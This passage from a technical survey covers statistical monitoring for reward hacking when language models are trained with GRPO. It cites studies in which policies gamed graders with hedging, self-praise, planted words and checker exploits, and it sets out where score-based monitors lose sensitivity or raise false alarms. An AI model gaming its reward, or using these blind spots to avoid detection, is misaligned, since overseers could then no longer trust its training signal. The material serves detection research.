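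### Small groups cannot contain extreme outliers

A developer could instead look for individual scores far from their group's mean. The common rule of flagging scores more than three standard deviations away doesn't work in groups of ten or fewer, because no score can be that far from the mean.

To see why, suppose that one score lies a distance d above the mean of G scores. The other deviations must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(G − 1). The variance is then at least d²/(G − 1), and if s is the group's standard deviation,

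d / s ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit is 2.6 for eight outputs, 3 for ten, and 3.9 for sixteen. These figures use the standard deviation with G in the denominator; using G − 1 instead gives slightly lower limits.

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which one output earns a high score and all the others score 0. Ordinary GRPO then gives the high-scoring output an advantage of √(G − 1) and each of the others −1/√(G − 1), however high the top score is. In the running example with groups of 16, raising a lone exploit's score from 4 to 40 increases its advantage only from about 2.7 to 3.85.

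The outlier also changes the training signal for the other outputs in its group. Tian and colleagues point out that an unsupported score shifts the mean and standard deviation used to calculate every advantage in the group, so reducing that output's weight afterwards doesn't correct the other advantages. With a score of 40 in the group, two ordinary outputs that differ by one point in quality have advantages that differ by 0.1 instead of about 1. The model then learns very little from that prompt except to repeat the exploit.

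Comparing each score with the mean and standard deviation of the other 15 gives a value with no upper bound. For normally distributed scores, this value follows a t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom after a small correction. With a false-alarm rate of one in 741 per output, the test flags about 60% of lone exploits in the running example. A fixed threshold of 3 flags 84% at the same false-alarm rate, but it requires knowledge of the ordinary scores. When two outputs to the same prompt use the exploit, the test usually misses both. Each exploit inflates the standard deviation used to test the other, so the typical value for each drops to about 2.5, well below the cutoff of 3.6.

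### Honest learning follows the same curve

The formula for the spread applies to any behavior that separates the scores into two groups. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, describe how math problems typically move during training from never solved, through solved about half the time, to always solved. The variance in success on these problems starts low, rises and then falls, as it does with an exploit. A rising spread therefore indicates that the policy is acquiring some behavior on that prompt, but doesn't show which behavior.

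High spread is desirable for training. Kim and colleagues show that the GRPO update is largest when the outcomes within a group are most uncertain. Their method, Pilot-Commit, first generates a few outputs per prompt, then generates the rest only for prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%. GRPO needed up to 1.9 times as many outputs to reach the same accuracy on math benchmarks. If an exploit could fool the answer checker, this rule would generate extra outputs for prompts on which the exploit was spreading. It would also remove a prompt from later sampling once all its trial outputs passed, so fully exploited prompts would disappear from the data available to a monitor.

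Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact relationship for graders that answer only right or wrong. If k of G outputs are correct, the group's standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

The GRPO update for a prompt equals s, the standard deviation of its scores, times the difference between the average direction that favors the correct outputs and the average direction that favors the incorrect ones. When all outputs receive the same score, s is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick call this a *silent group*. Its probability is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate and G is the number of outputs.

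Applied to 215,608 math problems with known success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, this formula gives 44% of prompts that would be silent with groups of 8 and 32% with groups of 16. About 11% would be silent at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 recorded attempts or in none. In a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts, the proportion of silent groups rose toward one as the policy mastered more prompts.

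When a checker scores the outputs, the average spread within prompts falls over a successful run, so a baseline fixed early in training becomes too high to reveal a later exploit. Spread also falls to zero once every output to a prompt uses an exploit that always passes the checker. GRPO's comparison of those outputs then neither strengthens nor weakens the exploit. Some training recipes, such as DAPO, discard and replace groups with zero spread. A monitor has to read the scores before that step, or it will miss the prompts where every output uses the exploit.

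### Spread that comes from the grader

Learned reward models rarely produce silent groups, because they give different scores even to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *oversensitivity*. One of its prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored the men's singles champion at −1.3 and one of the men's doubles champions at −19.3, though both answers are correct. It scored a wrong answer at −18.8, slightly higher than the correct doubles answer.

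Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties separately. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers receive the same score, within a tolerance. On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%. The other three reward models tested had specificities between 35% and 45%. A reward model can therefore be very reliable at scoring better answers above worse ones and still spread out the scores of equally good answers.

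An exploit's score has to exceed the ordinary variation in scores for the same prompt. The more a grader's scores for equally good answers vary, the less a given exploit stands out.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small score differences matter for training too. A group of equally good answers whose scores differ by 0.1 receives advantages as large as a group whose scores differ by several points. If the differences follow a pattern, the policy can learn it. To demonstrate this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs of which 80% concerned following instructions and 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly". The policy trained against it hedged more and more, and its success at the task eventually fell. Once such a habit appears in every output, it no longer contributes to the spread of scores.

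Their remedy is to score each output several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate the score's uncertainty. Scores that are close together relative to this uncertainty form a cluster, and every output in the cluster gets the same whole-number reward. With these rewards, the policy in the hedging experiment kept its task performance. In 24 comparisons with four existing reward models, training on the clustered scores improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 and caused no significant losses in the rest. All of these experiments used a single base model.

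Whether the spread rises or falls during training can depend on the type of grader. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two graders to score the same outputs from the start and step 120 of a writing run. Under a checklist, the average within-prompt spread fell from 0.100 to 0.050, and the proportion of groups with no spread rose from 19% to 53%. Under a continuous quality score, the average spread rose from 0.024 to 0.038, and the proportion of groups with no spread fell from 50% to 34%.

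Li and colleagues use within-prompt variance as a sign of a healthy reward, since GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose outputs all score the same. Their system, EvoRS, has a language model revise the grader during training when it finds evidence of exploits, gaps or vanishing score differences. They compared it with several other ways of writing the scoring rubric. A language model checked the final outputs for a fixed list of hacking patterns, such as invented statistics and claims to have met the requirements.

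| Rubric | Writing: variance | Writing: outputs with hacking | Roleplay: variance | Roleplay: turns with hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rubric for the task | 0.0010 | 13.8% | 0.0029 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 0.0014 | 14.7% | 0.0061 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 0.0011 | 11.0% | 0.0137 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 0.0025 | 6.5% | 0.0063 | 5.3% |

The method with the highest variance in writing had the least hacking, while the method with the highest variance in roleplay had the most. Two roleplay methods had nearly the same variance, 0.0061 and 0.0063, but their hacking rates were 8.5% and 5.3%. Each variance comes from that method's own grader, so the variances are not strictly comparable, but they don't support a rule that high or low variance alone indicates hacking.

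Li and colleagues give a similar reason not to rely on variance alone. A penalty for flawed outputs widens the spread by lowering some scores, which may add noise rather than useful distinctions. In the running example, the variance rises by the same amount whether 5% of outputs score −4 or 5% are exploits that score 4. A monitor can distinguish these cases by checking whether the scores that moved lie above or below the group mean.

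### Scoring each output twice

Tian and colleagues prove that any distribution of scores from one grader could come from an honest policy or from an exploiting policy with lower true rewards. Without further assumptions about what honest scores look like, no test on those scores can distinguish the two, including tests of within-prompt spread.

The STAR-GRPO method obtains two scores for each output and uses the difference between them. Real quality that raises both scores cancels out in this difference, much as prompt difficulty cancels out within a group. The method gives less weight to an output whose training score is unusually high relative to its second score. It does this before calculating the group's mean and scale, which keeps a suspicious score from distorting the advantages of the other outputs.

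In one experiment, a policy could exploit a mismatch between its vocabulary and the reward model's. Under ordinary GRPO, the exploitable score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and the average output had reached the length limit by step 235. With STAR-GRPO, the score on properly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. However, that run optimized the properly converted score directly, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

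A second experiment, on medical questions, is more informative because both methods optimized the same rubric score. STAR-GRPO also used a second judge without the rubric, but only to set the weights. A third judge, not used in training, rated average quality at 0.317 with STAR-GRPO and 0.271 with ordinary GRPO. The gap between the rubric score and the third judge's score shrank from 0.294 to 0.232. STAR-GRPO requires a second scoring call for every output, and it cannot detect a flaw that both judges share.

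### Comparing the same prompts across checkpoints

Comparing outputs to the same prompt at two points in training also cancels out prompt difficulty. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) made this comparison with small policies, about the size of GPT-2. The study matched 64 prompts across checkpoints (saved versions of each policy), which gave 1,920 transitions from one checkpoint to the next. A reward model supplied the training score. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated helpfulness from 1 to 10.

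Abahana counted a transition as reward hacking if the training score rose while the Anthropic judge's rating fell. This happened in 127 of the 1,920 transitions, or 6.6%. The highest rate, 14.45%, occurred under proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed hacking but the averages over all prompts never did. An average can hide such cases. For example, if the judge's rating falls by 3 points on 9 of 64 prompts and rises by 0.6 on the other 55, the mean rating still rises.

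The counts are harder to interpret than the rates suggest, because almost any movement in opposite directions qualifies. In the setting with the highest rate, both scores changed in 120 of 256 transitions:

| | Judge's rating rose | Judge's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rose | 26 | 37 |
| Training score fell | 30 | 27 |

If the two scores had moved independently, about 34 transitions would have landed in the hacking cell, compared with the 37 observed, so the 14.45% rate can't be read as the frequency of learned exploits. Real hacking may still have occurred, and some of the published examples are convincing. In one, advice about tax software turned into praise for invented products while the training score rose.

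Using only one output per prompt at each checkpoint adds noise. In the running example, the difference between two single ordinary scores has a standard deviation of 1.41. The difference between two means of 16 outputs would have a standard deviation of 0.35, so a shift of one point would stand out.

Abahana also trained a logistic regression to predict which transitions would be hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. These included the training score, both judges' ratings, the KL divergence, and the length and repetitiveness of the output. The model's AUC was 0.821, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking transition receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen transition of another kind. Random guessing would give 0.5.

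At the reported cutoff, the model caught 78.9% of the hacking transitions (its *recall*), but only 16.7% of its alarms were correct (its *precision*). About 38 of the 576 transitions in the test set were hacking. The model flagged about 180 transitions, nearly a third of the total, and 30 of those alarms were correct. The AUC doesn't reflect this because, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how rare hacking is. Abahana therefore recommends using the model to choose which outputs to review, not to certify that a run is safe.

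The study's data split also makes the result look better than it would be in a new run. Abahana assigned transitions at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both parts. Of the 64 prompts, 38 had more than one hacking transition. A model could have learned to recognize those prompts from the typical length and scores of their outputs. Testing on unseen prompts and runs would show whether the model can warn of hacking transitions there too, and Abahana lists this among the next steps.

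Part of the predictive power may have a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. The strongest predictor was a high rating from the judge at the earlier checkpoint, and a low training score also predicted hacking. An unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low score by a higher one, even if the policy doesn't change. A drop in the judge's rating combined with a rise in the training score meets the study's definition of reward hacking.

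## False alarms and delay when a test runs at every training step

The detection rates so far are for one test on one batch. A monitor repeats the test at every training step, so false alarms accumulate even when the error rate is low. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps without an exploit, and the chance that it raises none is about 5 in 10²³.

Running several tests at each step produces more false alarms than running one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends watching five signals and fixing a threshold for each before the run. If five independent tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would fire at about 226 of every 1,000 clean steps. Tests on the same scores tend to fire together, so the actual number would be between 50, the number for a single test, and 226.

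These figures assume that each test has its intended false-alarm rate, but the dip test gives fewer false alarms than intended when scores follow a bell curve and more than intended when scores have been rounded.

The usual measure of false alarms for a continuous monitor is the *average run length* to a false alarm, the mean number of steps before the first alarm when no exploit is present. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal. A 5% test on independent batches has an average run length of 20 steps. False alarms can come at any time, so even with an average run length of 10,000 steps, a training run of 1,000 steps would have about a 10% chance of at least one.

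### Stricter cutoffs

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 steps below 5%, each test must use a p-value threshold of 0.00005. In the running example, this raises the calculated number of scores above 3 needed for an alarm from three to seven per batch.

At an exploit share of 1%, the stricter cutoff lowers the detection rate per step from 87% to 24%. But the exploit persists across steps, so the average wait for a detection is only about four steps. At a share of 0.5%, the detection rate falls from 54% to 2.6%, and the average wait grows to about 38 steps.

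The rlwatch documentation page on *reward hacking* suggests a milder correction: a dip-test cutoff of 0.01 or 0.001 for stricter detection. It notes that a lower cutoff also finds fewer real cases. An exactly calibrated test with a cutoff of 0.001 would still give one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average.

Another option is to require several bad readings in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) simulated a computing cluster that stops a training run after a set number of consecutive declines in its held-out evaluation score. The main workload had about 160 runs that trained on human feedback, and 60% of them were hacking their reward. Stopping after one decline ended 127 runs, stopping after two ended 93, and stopping after four ended 2. Evaluations took place after every 15% of training, so most runs finished before four consecutive declines could occur.

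### The CUSUM chart

Both corrections discard information. The Bonferroni correction treats each batch separately, so five high scores at each of three successive steps raise no alarm if the cutoff is seven. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, adds up the evidence from successive steps.

The evidence from one step is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is with an exploit than without. Counts of rare events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, whose only unknown is its mean. In the running example, the mean number of scores above 3 is 0.69 without an exploit and 4.99 at an exploit share of 1%. For a count of x, the log-likelihood ratio is

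x × ln(4.99/0.69) − (4.99 − 0.69) ≈ 1.98x − 4.30

The chart then works as follows:

1. Start the running total W at 0.
2. At each step, count the scores above 3 and calculate 1.98x − 4.30.
3. Add the result to W. If W is now negative, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

A count of 2 or less lowers the total, and a count of 3 or more raises it. If six successive steps have counts of 1, 0, 3, 0, 4 and 6, the total after each step is 0, 0, 1.6, 0, 3.6 and 11.2. Without the reset to zero, a long clean period would build up a large negative total, which a later exploit would first have to cancel.

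*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) cites Gary Lorden's result that a threshold of b = ln β is enough for an average run length of at least β steps. For 10,000 steps, that threshold is 9.2. Apart from resets, W falls by an average of 2.9 per step without an exploit and rises by 5.6 with one, so the alarm should come after about two steps of an exploit. Calculated over the chart's possible paths, the chance of an alarm is 57% by the second step and 83% by the third.

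Lorden's threshold is conservative. In this example, a threshold of 9.2 gives an average run length of about 90,000 steps, because counts are whole numbers and the total usually jumps well past the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 gives an average run length of about 10,000 steps and shortens the average delay from about 2.5 steps to 2.

At a 1% share of exploits, a test on single batches is almost as fast as the CUSUM chart. A test that raises an alarm when six scores in a batch exceed 3 has a similar average run length and takes 2.6 steps on average to detect the exploits. The CUSUM chart's advantage is much larger for rarer exploits. At a share of 0.25%, a batch contains about one exploit, and the single-batch test takes about 105 steps, compared with about 16 for a CUSUM chart designed for that share.

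However, the chart has to be designed for a small enough share. The one above assumes 1%, and its total falls on average at any share below about 0.35%. A developer who doesn't know how common an exploit will be can run two or three charts designed for different shares in parallel, but this causes more false alarms.

### Lorden's relation between delay and false alarms

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how quickly any rule can react to a change. The delay depends on when the change occurs and what the data looked like beforehand. Lorden took the worst case over both and looked for the rule with the smallest average delay in that case, among all rules with at least a given average run length. For long average run lengths, the smallest possible delay is approximately

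delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Here D is the per-step KL divergence of the data after the change from the data before it. It equals the average rise in the log-likelihood ratio per step, which is 5.6 in the running example. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rarer, and Veeravalli and Banerjee credit later work with showing that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

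Because delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, reducing false alarms adds little delay when an exploit is easy to detect. In the running example, raising the average run length from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds ln(100)/5.6, or 0.8 steps. At a share of 0.25%, D is 0.58, so the same increase adds about eight steps.

A larger D also shortens the delay. Counting scores above 3 ignores how far above 3 they are. The full likelihood ratio for all 512 scores has a D of about 17, enough to detect a 1% share in a single step on average. But computing it requires the exact shape of both distributions, which developers rarely know.

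*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same bound to text as a language model generates it. The smallest possible delay between the start of a hallucination and an alarm is about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 0.01. As in the running example, this figure depends on a simple model of how the data change.

### E-values and confidence sequences

Developers also check their monitors whenever they like and decide whether to continue based on what they see. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values no longer guarantee the stated false alarm rate when developers do this. If they keep testing until the p-value falls below 0.05, it eventually will, even if no exploit exists.

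*E-values* avoid this problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number whose average, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Multiplying the e-values from successive steps gives an *e-process*. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often it can become large:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the run lasts and whenever the developer looks.

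In the running example, the likelihood ratio e^(1.98x − 4.30) is an e-value. A count of 0 gives 0.014, a count of 2 gives 0.7 and a count of 5 gives about 270. The average over clean batches is 1, but 97% of them give a value below 1, so the product over training steps shrinks quickly. After 100 clean steps it is typically about e⁻²⁹³. If an exploit appeared then, the product would take more than 50 steps to reach 20.

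Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by combining e-processes that start at different times. One version takes the largest of them, as CUSUM does, and another adds them up. Raising an alarm when the combined value reaches 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 steps if no change occurs. The method doesn't require a known distribution after the change, and it can work with dependent data if each e-value satisfies the definition conditional on the past.

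A developer can instead limit false alarms over the whole run by averaging 1,000 e-processes, one starting at each step and each equal to 1 until it starts. Raising an alarm when the average reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm during the run to at most 5%. The e-process that starts with the exploit is enough to trigger the alarm once it reaches 20,000. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, slightly above the CUSUM threshold of 9.2, so detection still takes about two steps.

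A *confidence sequence* is the corresponding tool for estimates. It gives an interval at every step, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval gives this assurance only at a single step chosen in advance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes how to use confidence sequences when the baseline is unknown. One sequence runs forward from the start, another runs backward from the latest step, and the monitor reports a change when their intervals no longer overlap. For rewards, this could detect a change in the rate of scores above 3 without reference scores, but genuine improvement would also change that rate.

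### When the batches are not independent

The guarantee for an e-process holds only if the null hypothesis accurately describes a clean run. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested what happens when it doesn't by monitoring the errors of a program that continually corrects time-series forecasts. The null hypothesis was that the errors were exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If that had been true, the monitor should have fired in at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncontaminated data, but it fired in all of them.

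The monitor worked on artificial errors that were truly exchangeable, firing in at most 1 of 60 runs. Replacing it with e-detectors didn't help, because they also fired in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

In another test, Han and Qu gave the forecasting program artificial data with no drift. The monitor still fired in all 60 runs, within the first 67 steps. The program's own errors therefore broke the assumption, although the test doesn't show which part of the program caused them. The program adjusts itself in response to its errors. Reinforcement learning has a similar loop, since each batch of scores changes the policy that produces the next batch, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with rewards.

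Successive batches are also dependent for simpler reasons. DeepSeek split each set of 8,192 outputs into 16 batches, so 16 successive steps used outputs from the same version of the policy. Suppose neighboring counts have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The variance of a sum over many steps is then three times as large as for independent counts. A CUSUM chart adds up these fluctuations, so it gives more false alarms. A test on single batches gives as many false alarms on average as it would with independent counts, but they come in clumps.

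Dependence between scores in the same batch also makes false alarms more common. If 30% of the variance in ordinary scores comes from differences between prompts, the mean number of scores above 3 stays at 0.69, but the variance of that number rises by about a quarter. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered events, about one clean batch in 4,200 has seven or more high scores, compared with about one in 125,000 when scores are independent.

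Shuffling scores within prompts gives a p-value that allows for this clustering:

1. For each prompt in the batch, collect the policy's scores and stored reference scores for the same prompt.
2. Count how many of the policy's scores exceed 3.
3. Randomly reassign the labels "policy" and "reference" among the scores for each prompt, keeping the number of each label fixed, and count again.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a count at least as high as the real one, with the real assignment included as one of the shuffles.

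If the policy and the reference policy have the same score distribution on each prompt, every assignment of labels within each prompt is equally likely, even if scores differ between prompts. The number of reference outputs limits how small the p-value can get. With 16 policy and 16 reference outputs per prompt, five high scores on five different prompts, all from the policy, have a p-value of 1/2⁵, or 0.03. With 64 reference outputs per prompt, the p-value is 1/5⁵, or 0.0003. Meeting the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00005 would take 15 such prompts with 16 reference outputs each, or 7 with 64.

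### Changing prompts, graders and scores

A change in the prompts can raise or lower the false-alarm rate. If a quarter of the prompts in a batch are easier and their ordinary scores average 1 point higher, the expected number of scores above 3 rises from 0.69 to 3.4. An alarm that fires at five or more such scores would then go off in about 26% of these batches. A curriculum that moves on to harder prompts makes false alarms rarer, but it also hides real exploits if their scores fall too.

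The best control is a fixed set of probe prompts that the policy never trains on. Generating 512 probe outputs every ten steps increases sampling by about 10% and lets the developer compare scores on the same prompts throughout training. The drawbacks are that up to ten steps can pass before the next check and that the exploit might not work on any of the probe prompts.

Updating the grader can also shift every score up or down, because a retrained reward model may have a different zero point. A rise of 1 point would increase the expected number of scores above 3 to 11.6, and the CUSUM chart would typically give an alarm at once. The developer should store the text of the reference outputs as well as their scores, regrade them after each update, and restart the chart from zero. Regrading also distinguishes the two possible causes, because only the grader can change the scores of stored text.

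Genuine improvement usually makes false alarms more frequent, especially with a CUSUM chart. Once ordinary scores have risen by about 0.37 standard deviations, the expected count exceeds 2.2 and the chart's running total climbs on average. After a rise of 0.5 standard deviations, the chart gives a false alarm within about five steps. A test that fires on a count of five or more does so in only 22% of individual batches after the same rise, but it will also give a false alarm soon if the improvement lasts.

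rlwatch has a separate alarm for a steady drift in the average reward. Its page on *reward drift* warns that reward should climb early in training, and suggests ignoring the first 100 or 200 steps if the reward legitimately rises that long. A longer warm-up prevents early false alarms but leaves any exploit that appears during it undetected.

A better remedy is to move the threshold as the policy improves, using the reweighted reference scores described earlier. Another is to design the chart for the worst baseline the developer will accept. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) analyzes this approach, which uses the pair of distributions that are hardest to tell apart. If genuine improvement could raise scores by up to 0.5 points, the highest clean count is 3.2 per batch, while an exploit share of 1% with no improvement gives 5.0. A CUSUM chart designed for these two values stays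 within its false-alarm limit for any improvement up to 0.5 points. But D drops from 5.6 to 0.44, so detecting the exploit takes about 21 steps instead of two.

### Calibrating on clean runs

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by recording the monitor's readings throughout training runs known to contain no exploit. If a new clean run resembles m earlier ones, the chance that its highest reading exceeds all of theirs is 1/(m + 1). Setting the threshold at the highest reading from four clean runs therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 20% per run. A rate of 5% requires 19 clean runs, which is expensive for a large model.

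Kakati (2026) calibrated CUSUM and two related charts this way in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, but for image encoders rather than reward scores. The encoders abruptly lost some of what they had learned while most monitoring signals kept improving. For each of two model designs, Kakati set thresholds 10% above the highest reading from four control runs. One version of the method also subtracted the typical change at the same point in the control runs to correct for ordinary progress.

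Even the best combinations of signal and chart, chosen after the fact, gave an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. Two of the signals that reached 9 also gave false alarms in five to seven of the 13 runs without a decline. The charts did poorly because these signals barely responded to the decline. They worked much better on another signal, which Kakati could calculate only because the images came from a known generator. On that signal, CUSUM caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm.

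Thresholds set on clean runs may also fail in new conditions. *CURA* (2026) calibrated alarms for AI agents that operate computers. Under a new regime, its signals were less accurate but still useful, while the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. A developer who changes the model, the grader or the training data will probably need new clean runs.

No published study appears to report how often tests on grader scores give false alarms in clean language-model training runs. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews change detection on reward streams outside language models and warns that noise makes detectors unstable and slow. In six controlled runs, Wang, Hao and colleagues compared detectors that use the policy's outputs and found that some baselines fired too early. They measured how far each detector's alarm was from the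 onset of hacking, which doesn't give a false-alarm rate for clean runs.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) presents a test that changes features of an output that a policy might exploit, and flags gaming when these changes account for too much of the score. On four language-model tasks, 74.2% of the test's flags were correct, and it found 78.6% of the gaming. However, the test needs altered versions of the outputs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well tests on the original scores alone would work.

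The closest published figures are for EvalStop and come from simulated runs and held-out evaluation scores. Stopping after two consecutive declines ended 1.5% of healthy runs, rising to 14% when the evaluation was much noisier. The simulation drew the noise independently for each evaluation, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that correlated noise would probably produce more false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

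The share of alarms that are real depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, and 50 of them contain an exploit that lasts long enough for any of the monitors below to catch it. The calculation assumes independent batches and no honest improvement.

| Monitor | Clean runs with a false alarm | Flagged runs, clean and exploited | Share of flagged runs with an exploit |
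|---|---|---|---|
| Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate per step | 100% | 950 + 50 | 5% |
| Five or more scores above 3 | 52% | 494 + 50 | 9% |
| CUSUM, threshold 7.5 | 10% | 90 + 50 | 36% |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.2 | 1% | 10 + 50 | 83% |

The first monitor flags every run, so its alarm gives no information about which runs are clean. The second has a false-alarm rate of 0.07% per step, but ten of every eleven runs it flags are clean.

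In EvalStop's simulations, the share of correct stops also fell when fewer runs were hacking. It was 99.4% when 80% of the runs were hacking and 89.1% when 20% were. In the 20% case, the false-alarm rate on healthy runs was 2.4%. With the same error rates, only about 30% of stops would be correct if one run in 100 were hacking.

Whether 36% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone reads the five or so highest-scoring outputs, two false alarms for every real one waste little time. Stopping the run automatically would waste far more. In *CURA*, stopping every flagged agent lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing the flagged tasks to another system avoided that loss. In Han and Qu's experiments, the automatic response to false alarms made the forecasting program unstable on one dataset, where errors grew until some runs failed.

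## How much warning has been measured in training runs

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act, which depends on how quickly the exploit spreads. Several studies have measured this warning time in training runs, but they place the onset of reward hacking at different points, and most of their detectors use the outputs as well as, or instead of, the scores.

### From a rare exploit to a dominant one

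Training that favors an exploit raises its odds, the ratio ε/(1 − ε) of exploits to other outputs. In the simplest model of growth, each step multiplies the odds by the same factor eʳ, where r is the growth rate. The exploit share then follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and levels off near 100%. Going from a share a to a share b takes

steps = [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / r

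The exploit share takes (ln 99)/r steps, or about 4.6/r, to grow from 1% to 50%. That is 46 steps at a growth rate of 0.1 and 230 at a rate of 0.02. Halfway through this period, the share is only about 9%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking on tasks with an imperfect automatic check, shows how quickly hacking can increase. Some of its models first learned from example answers that included exploits. They exploited the check in almost no outputs when reinforcement learning began, but learned to do so within 100 steps. In two of these models, the share of outputs that exploited the check peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Of eight models trained without those examples, only two learned the exploit.

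### A judge with a planted bias

Measuring lead time requires runs with a known flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues created such runs with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge gives each output a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for a planted feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

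Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. They did four runs on each task set, and each run had a different planted feature. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare in ordinary answers for the policy to discover it.

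The definition of onset uses two measurements, each averaged over five neighboring steps. The mean gap between training score and clean score must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature must appear in 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the outputs that score at least 0.99. Each of the twelve threshold combinations gives a candidate step, and the most common candidate is the reference onset. Because each output gets either the whole bonus or none of it, a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of all outputs receive it.

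| Tasks and planted feature | Reference onset (range of candidates) | Detection agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
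| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

Exploitation began earlier for features that already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so ordinary learning did not favor it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

Once hacking had begun, it usually spread quickly. In every hacking run except the format run, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) within 100 steps. A rise from 20% to 60% in 100 steps corresponds to a logistic growth rate of 0.018 per step. At that rate, going from 1% to 50% takes about 260 steps.

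Two runs have more detailed figures. In the HealthBench run with planted words, the feature reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. This is a growth rate of about 0.1 per step, at which going from 1% to 50% takes 46 steps. In the format run, going from 20% to 30% took 140 steps, a rate of about 0.004 per step. At that rate, going from 1% to 50% would take about 1,200 steps. The format was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce, and even when told to use it, the model did so in only 66% of attempts.

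These percentages are for high-scoring outputs, where the feature is more common than in the whole batch. The growth rates still apply to the whole batch if the feature's effect on the odds of a high score stays constant.

The format run also shows how much the timing of onset depends on its definition. The format appeared in 20% of high-scoring outputs by step 171, but the reference onset came 130 steps later because the gap between the two scores was too small until then.

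### What score tests could see in these runs

CHERRL creates an exploit cluster by adding 0.5 to the score of every output with the feature. Whether the cluster stands out depends on how much the clean scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.125, the bonus would equal four standard deviations, as in the running example, but at 0.25 it would equal only two. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, centered two standard deviations apart, never form separate peaks, no matter in what proportion they are mixed. The dip test would then find nothing at any stage of the run.

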